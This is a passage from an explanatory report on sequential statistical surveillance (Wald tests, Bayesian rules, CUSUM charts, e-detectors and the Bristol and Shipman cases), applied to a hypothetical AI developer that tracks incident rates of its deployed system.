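The choice of *T* matters more. With *T* at 20, the test detects a 50 per cent rise, from four incidents a quarter to six, only about half the time. With *T* at 100, or just over six years, it detects such a rise 98 per cent of the time but takes about 21 months on average. The longer horizon also raises the critical value, so a doubling takes 6.7 months to detect instead of five. Li, Stewart and Rose, in *A Bayesian Approach to Sequential Analysis in Post-licensure Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (2020), object that analysts usually set the limit somewhat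 arbitrarily, and mention an influenza study that took the highest number of events in earlier years and added 20 per cent. They also ask what should happen after a signal. The test is then formally over, because it has used up its allowed probability of a false alarm, but nobody wants to stop monitoring a product that has just produced a signal.

Kulldorff and Silva defend long surveillance by comparing it with clinical trials. In a trial, extra patients are expensive, so researchers try to keep the final sample small. A surveillance system that is already running can continue for a few more months at little cost. A late signal is much worse than running longer, because most people who use the product are outside the monitored group and remain exposed until someone acts.

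### How often to look

Silva and Kulldorff (2015), in *Continuous versus group sequential analysis for post‐market drug and vaccine safety surveillance*, prove that for every group sequential design there is a uniformly better continuous design, so a firm does not need to test rarely to conserve its false alarm budget. In the settings they calculated, some continuous design always had a shorter expected time to signal than the best group design. They recommend collecting data as often as possible and testing whenever new data arrive.

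This is harder to reconcile with the tables than it first appears. If *T* stays at 20, waiting until ten events are expected before the first look raises the power against a doubling from 92 to 97 per cent, because there are fewer looks to correct for. But the average time to signal also rises, from 7.0 expected events to 10.8, which for the firm is almost three months. Extending *T* would recover the lost power under continuous testing, but it wouldn't recover the time lost by delaying the first look. The result also applies only when the analyst has calculated the thresholds for the number of looks taken, so it doesn't justify repeating an ordinary 5 per cent test every day.

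The opposite mistake is to calculate thresholds for continuous testing but test only occasionally. The threshold then corrects for looks that never happen, a problem that Sentinel Initiative's *ICPE 2018 Sequential and SequentialDesign Workshop* (2018) calls "alpha wasting". Li and colleagues simulated surveillance with ten looks and the standard continuous threshold. The actual false alarm rate was between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent instead of 5, and the test missed more real increases as a result. A firm that reviews incidents quarterly should use thresholds calculated for quarterly reviews. Silva and Kulldorff (2026) maintain free software that calculates thresholds for both continuous and periodic testing.

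### Ten signals in three years

The Vaccine Safety Datalink first used the maximised test in live surveillance on a meningococcal vaccine for adolescents, licensed in 2005. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* (2007) describes how analysts combined data from eight health plans every week. One version of the test compared cases among vaccinated adolescents with cases among matched people who had not had the vaccine, and another compared them with the number expected from past records. Soon after the launch, doctors and others voluntarily reported a small cluster of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The weekly tests found no increase, and vaccination continued. Davis says the results gave federal agencies timely reassurance, but that a firmer assessment would have needed a much larger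 study.

Leite (2018), in *Near real-time vaccine safety surveillance using United Kingdom electronic health records*, later tried the same method on British primary care records to look for Guillain-Barré syndrome after influenza vaccination. The power to detect anything less than a fourfold increase in risk was below 80 per cent.

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest account of the early years. The network covered 9.2 million people a year and monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each. In three years it produced ten signals, nine of which turned out to be spurious. The other, almost certainly the doubled seizure risk after the combined measles and chickenpox vaccine, led to a change in national vaccination policy.

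Five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each make 25 to 35 tests, which at a 5 per cent false alarm rate would be expected to produce one or two false signals. Nine false signals are too many to attribute to chance alone. The other causes Yih and colleagues list include imprecise background rates, real changes in how common a disease was, changes in how doctors coded it, unsuitable comparison groups and coding errors. A sequential threshold corrects for the number of looks at the data but not for these other causes.

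Davis reports that, during the system's development, analysts tried it on two vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Earlier studies had led them to expect fewer seizures with the newer vaccine, but the test suggested more. The health plans had improved their data collection over the years, so they recorded more seizures in the period when children were getting the newer vaccine. When the analysts controlled for this trend, they found the expected result. An AI developer that improves its incident logging should likewise expect to record more incidents, even if no more occur.

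Later studies have measured this problem with negative controls, outcomes that the product is not known to affect, so any signal is presumably false. *Bayesian safety surveillance with adaptive bias correction* (Bu, Schuemie and colleagues, 2024) used six American databases covering more than 360 million patients. The maximised test was set to a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, but its actual rate was about 27 per cent. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* found that comparisons with past rates wrongly flagged between 20 and 100 per cent of negative controls, depending on the design. A smaller study, *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, had a more favourable result. In records of about eight million insured people, the test detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two negative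 controls.

Comparing people with themselves can reduce the bias. Nieminen (2017), in *Vaccine safety surveillance with self-controlled study designs*, compared children's seizures in the first two weeks after measles-mumps-rubella vaccination with their seizures in the following four weeks, so differences between families or regions cancel out. The test correctly signalled when the estimated rate in the first period was 1.59 times that in the second. The firm could similarly compare incidents among the same users before and after a software update, as long as nothing else changed that week.

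The nine spurious signals did not damage the programme, because its staff investigated each one before anybody changed a policy. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, however, reviewed 18 studies of this type and found that two-thirds detected signals but did not follow them up with a robust study.

### Bayesian updating

A Bayesian analyst updates the probability of an excessive rate after each batch of data and does not keep a false alarm budget. For the same data, that probability does not depend on how many times the analyst has looked. Surveillance can also continue after a signal, and nobody has to set a limit in advance.

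Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on real records of fever-related seizures in young children after influenza vaccination in the 2010–2011 season. The maximised test signals when the log-likelihood ratio reaches 3.47, and the Bayesian rule signals when the 95 per cent interval for the relative risk is entirely above one.

| Week | Seizures observed | Expected | LLR | Bayesian interval for relative risk |
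|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.44 | 0.46 to 3.10 |
| 11 | 7 | 2.5 | 2.63 | 1.04 to 3.83 |
| 12 | 9 | 3.4 | 3.22 | 1.15 to 3.73 |
| 13 | 15 | 4.1 | 8.54 | 1.79 to 4.58 |

The Bayesian rule signalled in week 11 and the maximised test in week 13, after another 33,700 doses. By the end of the season there had been 26 seizures against about nine expected. Some of the delay came from the test's settings rather than the method. Its critical value of 3.47 assumes a limit of ten expected events and no minimum count. With the minimum of four events that Kulldorff and Silva later suggested, the critical value would have been 2.92 and the test would have signalled in week 12.

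Li and colleagues used simulations to measure the drawbacks of the earlier signals. These results are for the middle of three background rates, with ten looks at 50,000 doses each. The ranges reflect different priors.

| Measure | Bayesian rule | Maximised test |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms when there is no increase | 6–10% | 0.8% |
| Missed increases of 20% | 26–30% | 62% |
| Missed increases of 50% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.3% |
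| Average look at which a 20% increase signals | 4.4 to 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Average look at which a doubling signals | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.4 |

The Bayesian rule is much better at finding small increases, but it raises around ten times as many false alarms. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian rule, because the maximised test used thresholds meant for continuous testing with only ten looks, which kept its false-alarm rate far below the permitted 5 per cent. Thresholds set for ten looks would have been fairer and would probably have narrowed the gap. When Li and colleagues required a 97.5 per cent interval, the Bayesian rule had 3 per cent false alarms and missed 39 per cent of the small increases. For a doubling, neither method missed any increases and the difference in speed was slight.

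Repeated checks also increase the chance of a false alarm under Bayesian rules. If the firm uses its earlier prior and treats a false alarm as ten times as bad as a miss, it escalates when the probability of an excessive rate reaches 91 per cent. For the running total, that means triggers of 9, 14, 18 and 23 at the ends of the four quarters, almost the same as with unadjusted significance tests. If the true rate is exactly four per quarter throughout, the chance of a false alarm is 2 per cent in the first quarter and about 10 per cent over the year.

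A Bayesian would reply that this is the wrong thing to worry about. If the prior is right, at least 91 per cent of alarms will be justified when they occur, however often the firm looks. The sequential tests' limit on false alarms holds even if the prior is badly wrong. The Bayesian guarantee is arguably more useful for internal investigations, but a regulator that has to defend a suspension to a company with a very different prior will find the limit on false alarms easier to enforce. The firm can also get some of the benefit of both by choosing a Bayesian cutoff and then simulating how often it would raise a false alarm over a year.

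Neither approach corrects biased data by itself. Bu and colleagues reduced false alarms from about 27 per cent to about 5 per cent by building negative controls into a Bayesian model, and they report higher power than the maximised test at the same false alarm rate. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) uses negative controls to calibrate the maximised test instead, so either approach can be corrected. The correction has a drawback in both cases. In the study of historical comparisons, calibration restored the intended false alarm rate but caused the method to miss more real harms. The firm could find its own controls, such as complaints about billing. If these rise as fast as reports of dangerous advice, users have probably become more willing to complain, and the firm should check that before concluding that the advice has got worse.

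## Detecting that a rate has changed

A running total is much better at detecting that a system has been too dangerous from the start than that a safe system has become dangerous, because the earlier, safer quarters dilute the new evidence. Suppose the firm records four incidents in each of eight quarters and then eight in each of the next two. The total is 48 against a tolerated 40, which gives a p-value of 12 per cent. The last two quarters alone have 16 incidents against a tolerated eight, which gives a p-value of 0.8 per cent.

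The firm has to fix its test window beforehand but doesn't know when a deterioration will begin, so it can't just test the last two quarters. Statisticians call this problem change-point detection. Their methods either give old data less weight or search over every possible starting date and set an alarm limit that accounts for the search.

### Three charts for the same seven quarters

Suppose the firm's next seven quarterly counts are 3, 5, 4, 8, 7, 8 and 8. The first three look like a true rate of four and the last four look like a rate of eight, but no single count reaches the firm's trigger of nine.

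Shewhart's control chart uses only the latest count. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of four, the standard deviation is two, so the limit is ten and the chart signals at eleven. The firm's trigger of nine is the same kind of chart with a lower limit. Neither signals here, because a count of seven or eight is only mildly unusual. If the true rate is four, the chance that four given quarters all have seven or more is about 1 in 6,700, but the chart doesn't combine counts from different quarters. Many users add a rule that the chart also signals when two out of three successive points are more than two standard deviations above the mean. That wouldn't help the firm either, because it would require two counts of nine or more. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) say that rare adverse events need cumulative monitoring instead of a routine yearly check.

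The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, keeps some memory. After each quarter the analyst calculates

new average = 0.25 · count + 0.75 · old average

starting from the tolerated four. The latest quarter has a weight of 25 per cent, the one before it 19 per cent, the one before that 14 per cent, and a quarter from two years earlier about 2.5 per cent. The analyst chooses the weight. A higher one makes the chart quicker to pick up large jumps, and a weight of 100 per cent turns it back into a Shewhart chart. With a weight of 25 per cent, the average has a long-run standard deviation of 0.76, so a limit of three standard deviations is 6.27.

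The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, comes from Wald's test of four against eight. Wald's score changes by *k* · ln 2 − 4 after a quarter with *k* incidents. Dividing by ln 2 puts it in units of incidents, so the change becomes *k* − 5.77. The CUSUM adds a floor at zero:

S = max(0, S + count − 5.77)

The floor prevents a long good record from offsetting later bad results. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, show that the floor also carries out the search over starting dates. S always equals the highest score that Wald's test could have reached from any starting quarter. When S is zero, no starting date supports a rate of eight. The firm only has to store the current value of S, because the next value depends on that and the new count.

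| Quarter | Count | EWMA (limit 6.27) | CUSUM (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.06 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.04 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 7 | 5.53 | 3.46 |
| 6 | 8 | 6.14 | 5.69 |
| 7 | 8 | 6.61 | 7.92 |

The CUSUM crosses its limit in the sixth quarter and the EWMA in the seventh. A limit of 5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2⁵, so the CUSUM signals when some run of recent quarters is at least 32 times as probable at a rate of eight as at a rate of four. The maximised test on the running total has a log-likelihood ratio of 2.2 at the end of the sixth quarter, well short of its critical value, because it still gives the first three quarters full weight.

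The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change. It was last at zero after the third quarter, so investigators would first look at what happened around the start of the fourth, such as a software update.

Most people would not know what a score of 5.69 means. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, look for a chart that is statistically rigorous and easy for surgeons to use, and note that surgeons without statistical training can read a simple plot of observed minus expected events. For the firm, that plot would run −1, 0, 0, 4, 7, 11, 15, and a board could easily understand "15 more incidents than we said we would tolerate". The plot has no alarm limit, so it makes sense to show it beside the CUSUM.

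### False alarms against delay

A CUSUM that runs for ever is certain to raise a false alarm at some point, so a 5 per cent limit on false alarms over its lifetime isn't possible. Designers use the average run length instead, the mean time until the rule raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. Its counterpart is the statistical delay, the time between a rise in the true rate and the alarm if data arrive at once. (Late reports add to it.)

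For a simple quarterly trigger, the average run length is one divided by the chance of a false alarm in a quarter. For the trigger of nine, that is 47 quarters. The average run length of the CUSUM is harder to calculate because the analyst has to account for every path the score could take. The next table gives exact figures for both methods. Delays are averages in quarters and include the quarter in which the alarm sounds. The CUSUM delays are for a score that is at zero when the rise begins, which is the slowest case.

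| Rule | Average run length | Delay after a doubling, to 8 | Delay after a 50% rise, to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine or more in a quarter | 47 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Ten or more | 123 | 3.5 | 11.9 |
| Eleven or more | 352 | 5.4 | 23.5 |
| CUSUM with a limit of 5 | 165 | 3.0 | 8.7 |

The CUSUM beats the trigger of ten in every column. The trigger of nine is quicker still, but it raises false alarms three and a half times as often. If the firm lowered the CUSUM's limit to 3.3, the average run length would be about 54 quarters and the delay after a doubling 2.4, both slightly better than for the trigger of nine. The gain is small because a doubling is a large change, and a single quarter's count is often enough to detect it. The CUSUM is more useful when the rise is smaller or when the firm wants false alarms to be rare.

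If the rate doubles, even the shortest of these delays, three quarters, means 12 recorded incidents beyond what the firm tolerates, and about 24 that reach users.

Gary Lorden showed in 1971 how the two quantities are related when the average run length is long. To a first approximation, the shortest delay that any rule can achieve is

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / *I*

where *I* is the information per period, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average amount that one quarter's count adds to the log-likelihood ratio once the rate has risen. For Poisson counts that rise from λ₀ to λ₁,

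*I* = λ₁ · ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

A doubling from four to eight gives 8 · ln 2 − 4 = 1.55, and a rise from four to six gives 6 · ln 1.5 − 2 = 0.43. If the firm wants an average run length of 40 quarters, dividing ln 40 = 3.69 by these values gives delays of about 2.4 quarters after a doubling and 8.5 quarters after a 50 per cent rise.

The formula is rough at such short run lengths because it keeps only the term that dominates when the run length is very large. For the trigger of nine, it correctly predicts a delay of 2.5 quarters after a doubling, but it predicts 8.9 after a 50 per cent rise, when the true figure is 6.5. It is a better guide to how much the delay grows as false alarms become rarer. Since the run length enters through its logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 1.5 quarters to the delay after a doubling, but 5.3 quarters after a 50 per cent rise. Reducing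 false alarms therefore delays detection much more for a firm that wants to catch small deteriorations than for one that only worries about large ones.

George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule with the same average run length as the CUSUM has a shorter average delay in the worst case. The firm could get either rate wrong, however, and Wang and Xie stress that this result holds only if both are specified correctly, and that performance gets worse as the specified rates move away from the true ones.

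If the rate rises to five instead of eight, the score still falls by an average of 0.77 a quarter, and only a chance run of high counts will take it over the limit. To detect smaller increases reliably, a firm has to design the chart for them. For a test of four against six, it would subtract 4.93 each quarter instead of 5.77. It could also run both charts together, as long as it calculates the average run length for the pair. Underestimating the normal rate can cause false alarms. If the system's true rate has always been six but the firm estimated four from a short baseline, the chart will signal after 8.7 quarters on average, although nothing has changed. The alarm would be correct, however, if four were a tolerated rate derived from the board's limit.

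Even a chart with an average run length of 40 quarters has about a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in any given year. The average run length also applies to only one chart, and a regulator may monitor many. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* describes monitoring over 200,000 indicators at once. Even if each had an average run length of a thousand years, the regulator would get about 50 false alarms every quarter.

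Some designers prefer to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, note that this often makes detection slower. (E-detectors are recent relatives of the CUSUM that need fewer assumptions about the data.) In their setting, where nobody specifies in advance which rates are normal, a detector with this guarantee may never detect a change, so its average delay is infinite. For a system that may run for decades, the average run length seems the more sensible target, if somebody has time to investigate the false alarms.

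### Bristol and Shipman

Hospitals can't use a plain CUSUM, because a surgeon who accepts the sickest patients will have more deaths. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) adapts the method and illustrates it with cardiac surgery data that include 461 deaths within 30 days, a death rate of 6.6 per cent. The chart moves after every operation, by an amount that depends on the patient's predicted risk of death, *p*. For a test of whether the odds of death have doubled, the changes are

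after a death: ln(2 / (1 + *p*)); after a survival: −ln(1 + *p*)

If a patient with a 2 per cent risk of death dies, the score rises by 0.67, and if the patient survives, it falls by 0.02. For a patient with a 30 per cent risk, the score rises by 0.43 or falls by 0.26. A low-risk patient's death raises the score more because it is stronger evidence that the death rate has risen. An AI developer could weight incidents similarly if some kinds of session are known to be riskier than others.

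Two British scandals prompted much of the interest in these methods. One was at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many infants died after heart surgery. According to the Bristol Inquiry, the hospital had figures at the time. Its annual report for 1987 gave a death rate of 26.5 per cent for open-heart surgery in children under one, close to the most recent national figure of 21.8 per cent. The next year's report gave 37.9 per cent, against 22 per cent nationally. One bad year in a small unit could be chance, but from April 1991 to March 1995 the death rate for these operations was about twice that of other major centres.

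*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to the Bristol records from 1984 to 1995. With boundaries the researchers considered reasonable, the test could have raised an alarm after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published. An alarm then might have spared some of the infants who died in the following years. The test depended on the register because it needed a normal death rate for comparison. The researchers also set the boundaries after the events at Bristol were known, which makes it hard to judge whether they were reasonable. Somewhat reassuringly, the same method found no significant deviation in a London team of heart surgeons that nobody suspected.

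The other scandal involved Harold Shipman, a family doctor whom a public inquiry found to have killed at least 215 patients, with another 45 probable victims. Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied their test to deaths among his patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997. It would have raised an alarm in either 1985, 13 years before his arrest, or 1997, about one year before it, depending on the data source and the doctors they compared him with. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, mention only the earlier date, the end of 1985. By then, 64 of the 260 confirmed and probable victims were already dead, so even the earlier alarm would have come very late for detecting a murderer.

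Spiegelhalter and Best say that Shipman was only "theoretically detectable", since nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors. Nobody knew how many innocent doctors would have set off the same alarm, either. A team at Imperial College London, commissioned by the Shipman Inquiry, tried to find out by running CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors for 1993 to 1999, with limits chosen to allow for the number of doctors. Death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors even after the team adjusted for patients' ages, so it also allowed for differences between patients that the data didn't show.

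The monitoring flagged 12 doctors, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. If the rest of the country were similar, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have put about 300 innocent ones under suspicion over seven years. Spiegelhalter and Best still think monitoring is feasible with good data, as long as it is used as a screening tool. A cautious investigation would then follow in stages, starting with checks for data errors and differences between patients.

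Monitoring has become harder since then because patients now register with a practice instead of a single doctor, so the ordinary deaths among colleagues' patients dilute the deaths caused by one doctor. In simulations of average-sized Scottish practices over three years, a CUSUM's chance of detection was reliably above 50% only if the murderer killed ten patients a year. The firm could dilute its evidence in the same way if it counted incidents across all its products and only one had become dangerous.

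*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a risk-adjusted sequential test to 23,020 admissions for heart bypass surgery in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. Over 83 hospital-years, the test raised six alarms at three hospitals, while the state's public reports identified five cases of high mortality at two hospitals. The researchers ran the test in yearly increments, so the comparison doesn't show how much time continuous monitoring would have saved.

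### A trial of control charts in France

Replaying old records can show when an alarm would have sounded, but not whether anyone would have acted on it. *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts* (Duclos, Chollet and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial that tested this in 40 surgical departments across France. The trial assigned 20 departments to use control charts and 20 to carry on as usual. The analysis covered 155,362 adults who had digestive surgery either in the two years before the assignment (2014 and 2015) or in two years with the charts in use (2017 and 2018).

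Every quarter, the departments with charts received a set of Shewhart charts for each type of operation, showing deaths, intensive care stays, repeat operations and severe complications. A point more than three standard deviations from the hospital's own mean counted as a signal, as did two out of three successive points beyond two standard deviations. The teams displayed the charts as posters in the operating room and discussed them at meetings. In each department, a surgeon and a colleague led the work and kept a log of changes in care. In 18 of the 20 departments, the pair took part in all three training days, and all but one department introduced at least one improvement plan.

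The main outcome was a major adverse event (any of the four outcomes on the charts) within 30 days. The share of patients who had one rose from 11.0 to 12.0 per cent in the departments without charts, and from 10.9 to 11.1 per cent in those with them. After adjusting for differences between patients, Duclos and colleagues estimated that the programme had reduced the risk by 0.9 percentage points relative to usual care (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4), or one event prevented for every 114 patients. They estimated that it had avoided 93 deaths, but with an interval from 2 to 183. Severe complications did not change significantly.

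This is good evidence that the programme as a whole helped, but weaker evidence that the charts did, because the departments also got training, regular meetings and improvement plans, and staff knew which group they were in. Duclos and colleagues accept that attention to quality, more than the charts, could have produced the effect. The small number of signals supports this. A typical hospital had only three in two years, across as many as 28 charts, so most of the teams' discussions must have been about ordinary variation. The nine hospitals that followed the programme most closely improved most, but nobody had assigned them to do so, and they may have been better organised. The departments were also the first 40 of 134 eligible ones to respond, so they were probably keener than average.

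A firm with a risk threshold should be careful about centring a chart on the system's own past mean, as the French design did for each hospital. That method suits a team that wants to improve, but a hospital that had always been dangerous would have had a high mean, and its chart might never have signalled. The firm's CUSUM avoids this problem because its reference value of 5.77 is calculated from the tolerated rate of four and the feared rate of eight, not from the system's own record.

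## Continuous monitoring of deployed AI systems

The run lengths of the firm's CUSUM depend on the assumption that incidents follow a Poisson distribution. A developer whose users and software keep changing can seldom be sure of that, and it may check its logs every day rather than every quarter. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys tests that stay valid however often someone checks the data, many of which need no specific model of how the data vary.

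### A bet against the tolerated rate

Ramdas and colleagues explain the tests as bets. Imagine a gambler who doubts that the firm's true rate is four incidents a quarter or less. She starts with a stake of 1, and before each quarter she bets all of it on a high count, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly four. The quarter's count then multiplies her stake by

2^count · e^(−4)

This multiplier is the likelihood ratio from Wald's test of a rate of four against a rate of eight. At a true rate of four, 2^count averages e^4, so the multiplier averages 1. At lower rates it averages less than 1. The gambler therefore can't expect to make money while the rate is tolerable, which makes her stake over time an e-process, and a large gain is evidence against the firm.

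The firm raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/20, or 5 per cent. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as she has 20. In a game that is fair or worse, her average final stake can't be more than 1. If she reached 20 more than 5 per cent of the time, those wins alone would bring the average above 1.

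The maximised test needed an upper limit on surveillance to be set at the start. An e-process needs no such limit, and the firm can stop, continue or look again for any reason. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56 per cent admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance, a habit that would do no harm with an e-process.

This freedom raises the alarm thresholds only one or two incidents above the Pocock boundary, even though that boundary uses its whole 5 per cent in one year. The alarm sounds if the firm's running total reaches 11, 16, 22 or 28 incidents at the ends of the first four quarters respectively.

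Like the CUSUM, the bet is slow to detect increases smaller than the one it was designed for. At a true rate of six, the stake takes about 19 quarters to reach 20. The gambler can hedge by betting half of her stake on a rate of six, for which the multiplier is 1.5^count · e^(−2). She then reaches 20 in about eight quarters if the true rate is six. If the rate has doubled, the hedge delays the alarm by less than half a quarter.

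### Starting a new bet every quarter

Low counts at the start set the gambler back, as they did the running total. The table shows the results of three betting strategies on the counts from the CUSUM example, all with an alarm level of 20.

| Quarter | Count | One bet from the start | One stake split over all starting dates | A new stake of 1 every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
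| 2 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.28 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| 6 | 8 | 1.3 | 6.6 | 92 |
| 7 | 8 | 6.1 | 30 | 438 |

The single bet reaches only about 6 because the gambler's stake fell to a fortieth of its starting value in the first three quarters, and she has to win back the loss first. If she had started in the fourth quarter, she would have had 52 by the end of the sixth, well past the alarm level.

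The gambler doesn't know when to start, so she can place a new bet of 1 every quarter and add up what all her bets are now worth. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) develops this idea and calls the total an e-detector. If the games are fair, her total after *n* quarters can't exceed, on average, the *n* units she has put in, so it takes her at least 20 quarters on average to reach 20. In general, an alarm level of *A* guarantees an average run length (the average time to a false alarm) of at least *A* periods.

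If she looks only at her most successful bet instead of the total, the e-detector becomes a CUSUM. The firm's CUSUM limit corresponds to a stake of 32, so the theorem guarantees an average run length of at least 32 quarters, compared with 165 in the exact Poisson calculation. The guarantee is conservative because it has to hold for any data on which the bets are fair, and most of that margin is unnecessary if the firm's Poisson model is right. When nobody knows precisely how the system normally behaves, Shin and colleagues recommend using the total, which never raises an alarm later than the CUSUM does at the same alarm level.

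A long average run length does not rule out early false alarms. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, constructs a rule that nearly always raises an alarm at once and still has a long average run length. For example, a rule could sound after one quarter nine times out of ten and after 400 quarters the tenth time, for an average of about 41 quarters. E-detectors avoid this problem because, as Cao proves, their chance of a false alarm in the first *m* periods is at most *m*/*A*. A firm that wants at most a 5 per cent chance in the first four quarters would therefore set the alarm level *A* at 80. With the counts in the table, the total still passes that level in the sixth quarter, but the CUSUM does not pass it until the seventh.

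The middle column keeps the lifetime limit of 5 per cent. The gambler has only one unit to bet in total. She puts half of it on a bet that starts in the first quarter, a sixth on one that starts in the second, a twelfth on one that starts in the third, and so on, holding the rest in cash. The alarm sounds in the seventh quarter, one quarter later than with new stakes. Shin and colleagues point out that with this kind of scheme the delay grows with the logarithm of the date of the change. If the rise came in the fortieth quarter, the gambler would have only 1/1,640 of a unit to bet, and would need almost five extra quarters to make up for the smaller stake.

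Shin and colleagues tried their e-detector on the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They wanted to detect when the team's average winning margin rose from −1 or less to more than +1, while keeping the average run length at 1,000 games or more. They assumed only that no game would end with a margin above 80 points. The e-detector signalled during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. Fitting a standard model would have been difficult because both the average margin and its variability changed from season to season.

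### Bets without a Poisson model

The firm's bet depends on a model. If incidents come in bursts, with the same average of four a quarter but a variance of 12, the average of 2^count is infinite, so the bet heavily favours the gambler even though the system is within tolerance. Eleven incidents in the first quarter take her stake from 1 to 37. The chance of a first quarter at least that bad is 5.4 per cent, which already exceeds the 5 per cent limit on the chance of a false alarm over all quarters.

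Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, avoid the problem by betting on cases one at a time. Each case gets a score *z* between 0 and 1, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The rule is

new stake = old stake · (1 + *b* · (*z* − *r*))

where *r* is the tolerated average score and *b* is the size of the bet, which the gambler has to choose before she sees the case.

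Suppose clinicians review a random sample of the firm's answers, and the firm tolerates minor errors in at most 10 per cent of them. With *b* at 10/9, an error doubles the stake and a correct answer reduces it by a ninth. If exactly 10 per cent of answers are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. The only requirement is that the chance of an error in the next answer, given everything so far, is at most 10 per cent. Errors can otherwise follow any pattern.

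At an error rate of 20 per cent, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 67 answers. At 12 per cent it typically shrinks, because the bet is too large for an error rate so close to the limit. Timans and colleagues therefore base the size of the bet on past results. The gambler bets nothing while the past average is below the limit, and bets more the further the average rises above it.

Random review works only for fairly common errors. At the firm's tolerated rate, about eight severe incidents reach users in 20 million sessions. Clinicians who reviewed 1,000 random sessions a day would see one such incident about every seven years.

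Timans and colleagues compared their betting rule with three others. The simplest raises an alarm when the plain average of recent errors exceeds the tolerated error rate. The other two, like the betting rule, guarantee a limit on false alarms. One adds up the excess errors, and the other uses a standard bound for averages (the empirical Bernstein bound). They set both the tolerated error rate and the permitted false alarm rate at 10 per cent.

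All three datasets were public benchmarks. In one test, an image classifier had to recognise pictures unlike those it had learned from, and the researchers mixed in more and more of them. Another used satellite images in which land use changed over several years, and the third used records of a ship's gas turbine as it wore out. The researchers ran every test 50 times at many settings of the model's decision threshold. The table gives the average delay in time steps, with one new case per step. The figure in brackets is the share of settings at which false alarms exceeded 10 per cent.

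| Rule | Unfamiliar pictures | Satellite images | Gas turbine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 77 (71%) | 137 (3%) | 146 (9%) |
| Betting | 349 (0%) | 239 (0%) | 394 (0%) |
| Adding up excess errors | 444 (0%) | 314 (0%) | 438 (0%) |
| Empirical Bernstein | 833 (0%) | 329 (0%) | 1,077 (0%) |

In all three tests, the betting rule was the fastest of the rules with a guarantee. It took 1.7 to 4.5 times as long as the plain average, although the plain average was too unreliable on the pictures for its speed there to matter much. The betting rule raised no false alarms, so its false alarm rate was probably well below the 10 per cent allowed, and that caution caused some of the delay.

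The advantage of a guarantee also depended on how much data arrived. When 50 pictures came at each step instead of one, the plain average detected the problem after 74 steps and did not exceed the permitted false alarm rate in any setting, while betting took 131 steps. A developer that can check many outputs a day may find that a plain average with a sensible margin is good enough, but it would have to test this because the plain average comes with no guarantee.

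### Comparing deployed risk with accepted risk

For minor errors, the firm may have accepted whatever error rate it measured before launch instead of setting a fixed limit. In that case, it wants to know whether the deployed system is worse. Both rates are uncertain, and the estimate of the deployed rate must stay valid as data accumulate.

A 95 per cent confidence sequence gives a range for the true rate after every new case, with at least a 95 per cent chance that all of the ranges contain the true rate. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is reliable only for a single analysis planned in advance. One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a separate gambler betting against each possible rate, and to keep in the range only the rates whose gamblers have never reached 20 times their starting money. Because all the ranges have to be right at once, each is wider than an ordinary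 interval from the same data.

Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas used confidence sequences to design an alarm for deployed models in 2022. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, set out the rule, which fires when

lower bound on deployed risk > upper bound on accepted risk + tolerance

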